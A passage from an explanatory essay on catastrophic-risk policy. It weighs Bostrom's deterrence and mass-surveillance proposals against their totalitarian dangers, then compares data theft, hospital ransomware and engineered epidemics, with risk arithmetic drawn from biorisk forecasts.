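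Bostrom expects much less from deterrence. Prison won't deter a person who is willing to die, even if capture is certain. He also thinks halving the "apocalyptic residual", the number of willing attackers, might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose the number required could be anywhere from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of the six factors of ten, so the chance of that is about 5 percent.

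This reasoning applies to a technology that almost anyone can use. While attempts are rare, halving them nearly halves the risk. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, cutting attempts from ten to five reduces the chance that at least one succeeds from about 10 percent to about 5 percent, but cutting them from 1,000 to 500 leaves that chance above 99 percent. Deterrence and policing therefore do the most good before a dangerous capability spreads.

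### When the remedy is dangerous too

For technologies that do spread, Bostrom considers far more intrusive policing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI looks for suspicious activity and alerts human officers, who can send the police. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output.

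Such a system would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of 8 billion people, that would be 80 million innocent people, compared with about 8,000 dangerous ones. Bostrom imagines that after losing several cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that would require a false alarm rate no higher than about 0.01 percent.

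A government could also use the system to crush its opponents. Bostrom acknowledges that building the tools of "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use them for that purpose, and that a world government could fail everywhere at once. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. But he argues that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

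Hanson worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy, because an unlikely disaster that calls for more government power is hard to weigh against an equally unlikely one that such power might cause. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could also create more of the attackers it is meant to stop, because totalitarianism radicalizes people. His main example, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, makes the idea plausible but doesn't establish how large the effect is.

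Taking the hypothesis seriously doesn't require watching everybody. Bostrom himself suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of important equipment and more monitoring of disease outbreaks. These measures cover only some dangers, but they are much harder to use for oppression.

### Which failures society can bear

The same word, "failure", covers very different losses.

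| | Stolen customer database | Hospital shut by ransomware | Engineered epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Often millions of people, most of whom lose little | One hospital's patients, some of whom may die | About 2.5 million deaths in Righetti's central estimate, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million |
| Reversibility | Companies can compensate victims but can't recall the data | Staff can restore the computers, usually within weeks or months | Health workers may end the epidemic, but the deaths are permanent |
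| What defenders learn | A lot, if the owner notices the theft | A lot, because staff notice at once | A lot about one disease, but perhaps little about the next |

In 2017 thieves stole the records of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. The company agreed to pay at least $575 million, and Congress made it free to freeze a credit file, which makes stolen records harder to use. The weak form of the claim, that defenders eventually catch up, is usually enough for this kind of harm, but not for the theft of records that could get someone killed, such as a list of informants.

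Hospitals are a harder case. Ransomware shut down computers across Ireland's health service in May 2021, and full recovery took about four months. The service then published an independent review that other hospitals could learn from. But researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. A country can survive isolated attacks like these while defenders catch up, though some patients will die. It could not safely wait if one attack could close every hospital at once. Backups and separate systems help to limit the damage from each attack so that defenders can learn from it.

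For an engineered epidemic, only the strong form is enough, because harm must not rise even temporarily. Yearly deaths are also a misleading measure of this risk. Righetti's higher estimate corresponds to 14,000 expected deaths a year, but most years would have none and a rare year could have millions. Defenders would have to track the chance of an attack and its likely size instead.

Even a steady risk may be too high. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain capabilities. At a steady 1.5 percent, the chance of at least one such epidemic in 50 years would be 53 percent. Defenders who held the risk at 0.3 percent would satisfy the strong form, but the chance over 50 years would still be 14 percent.
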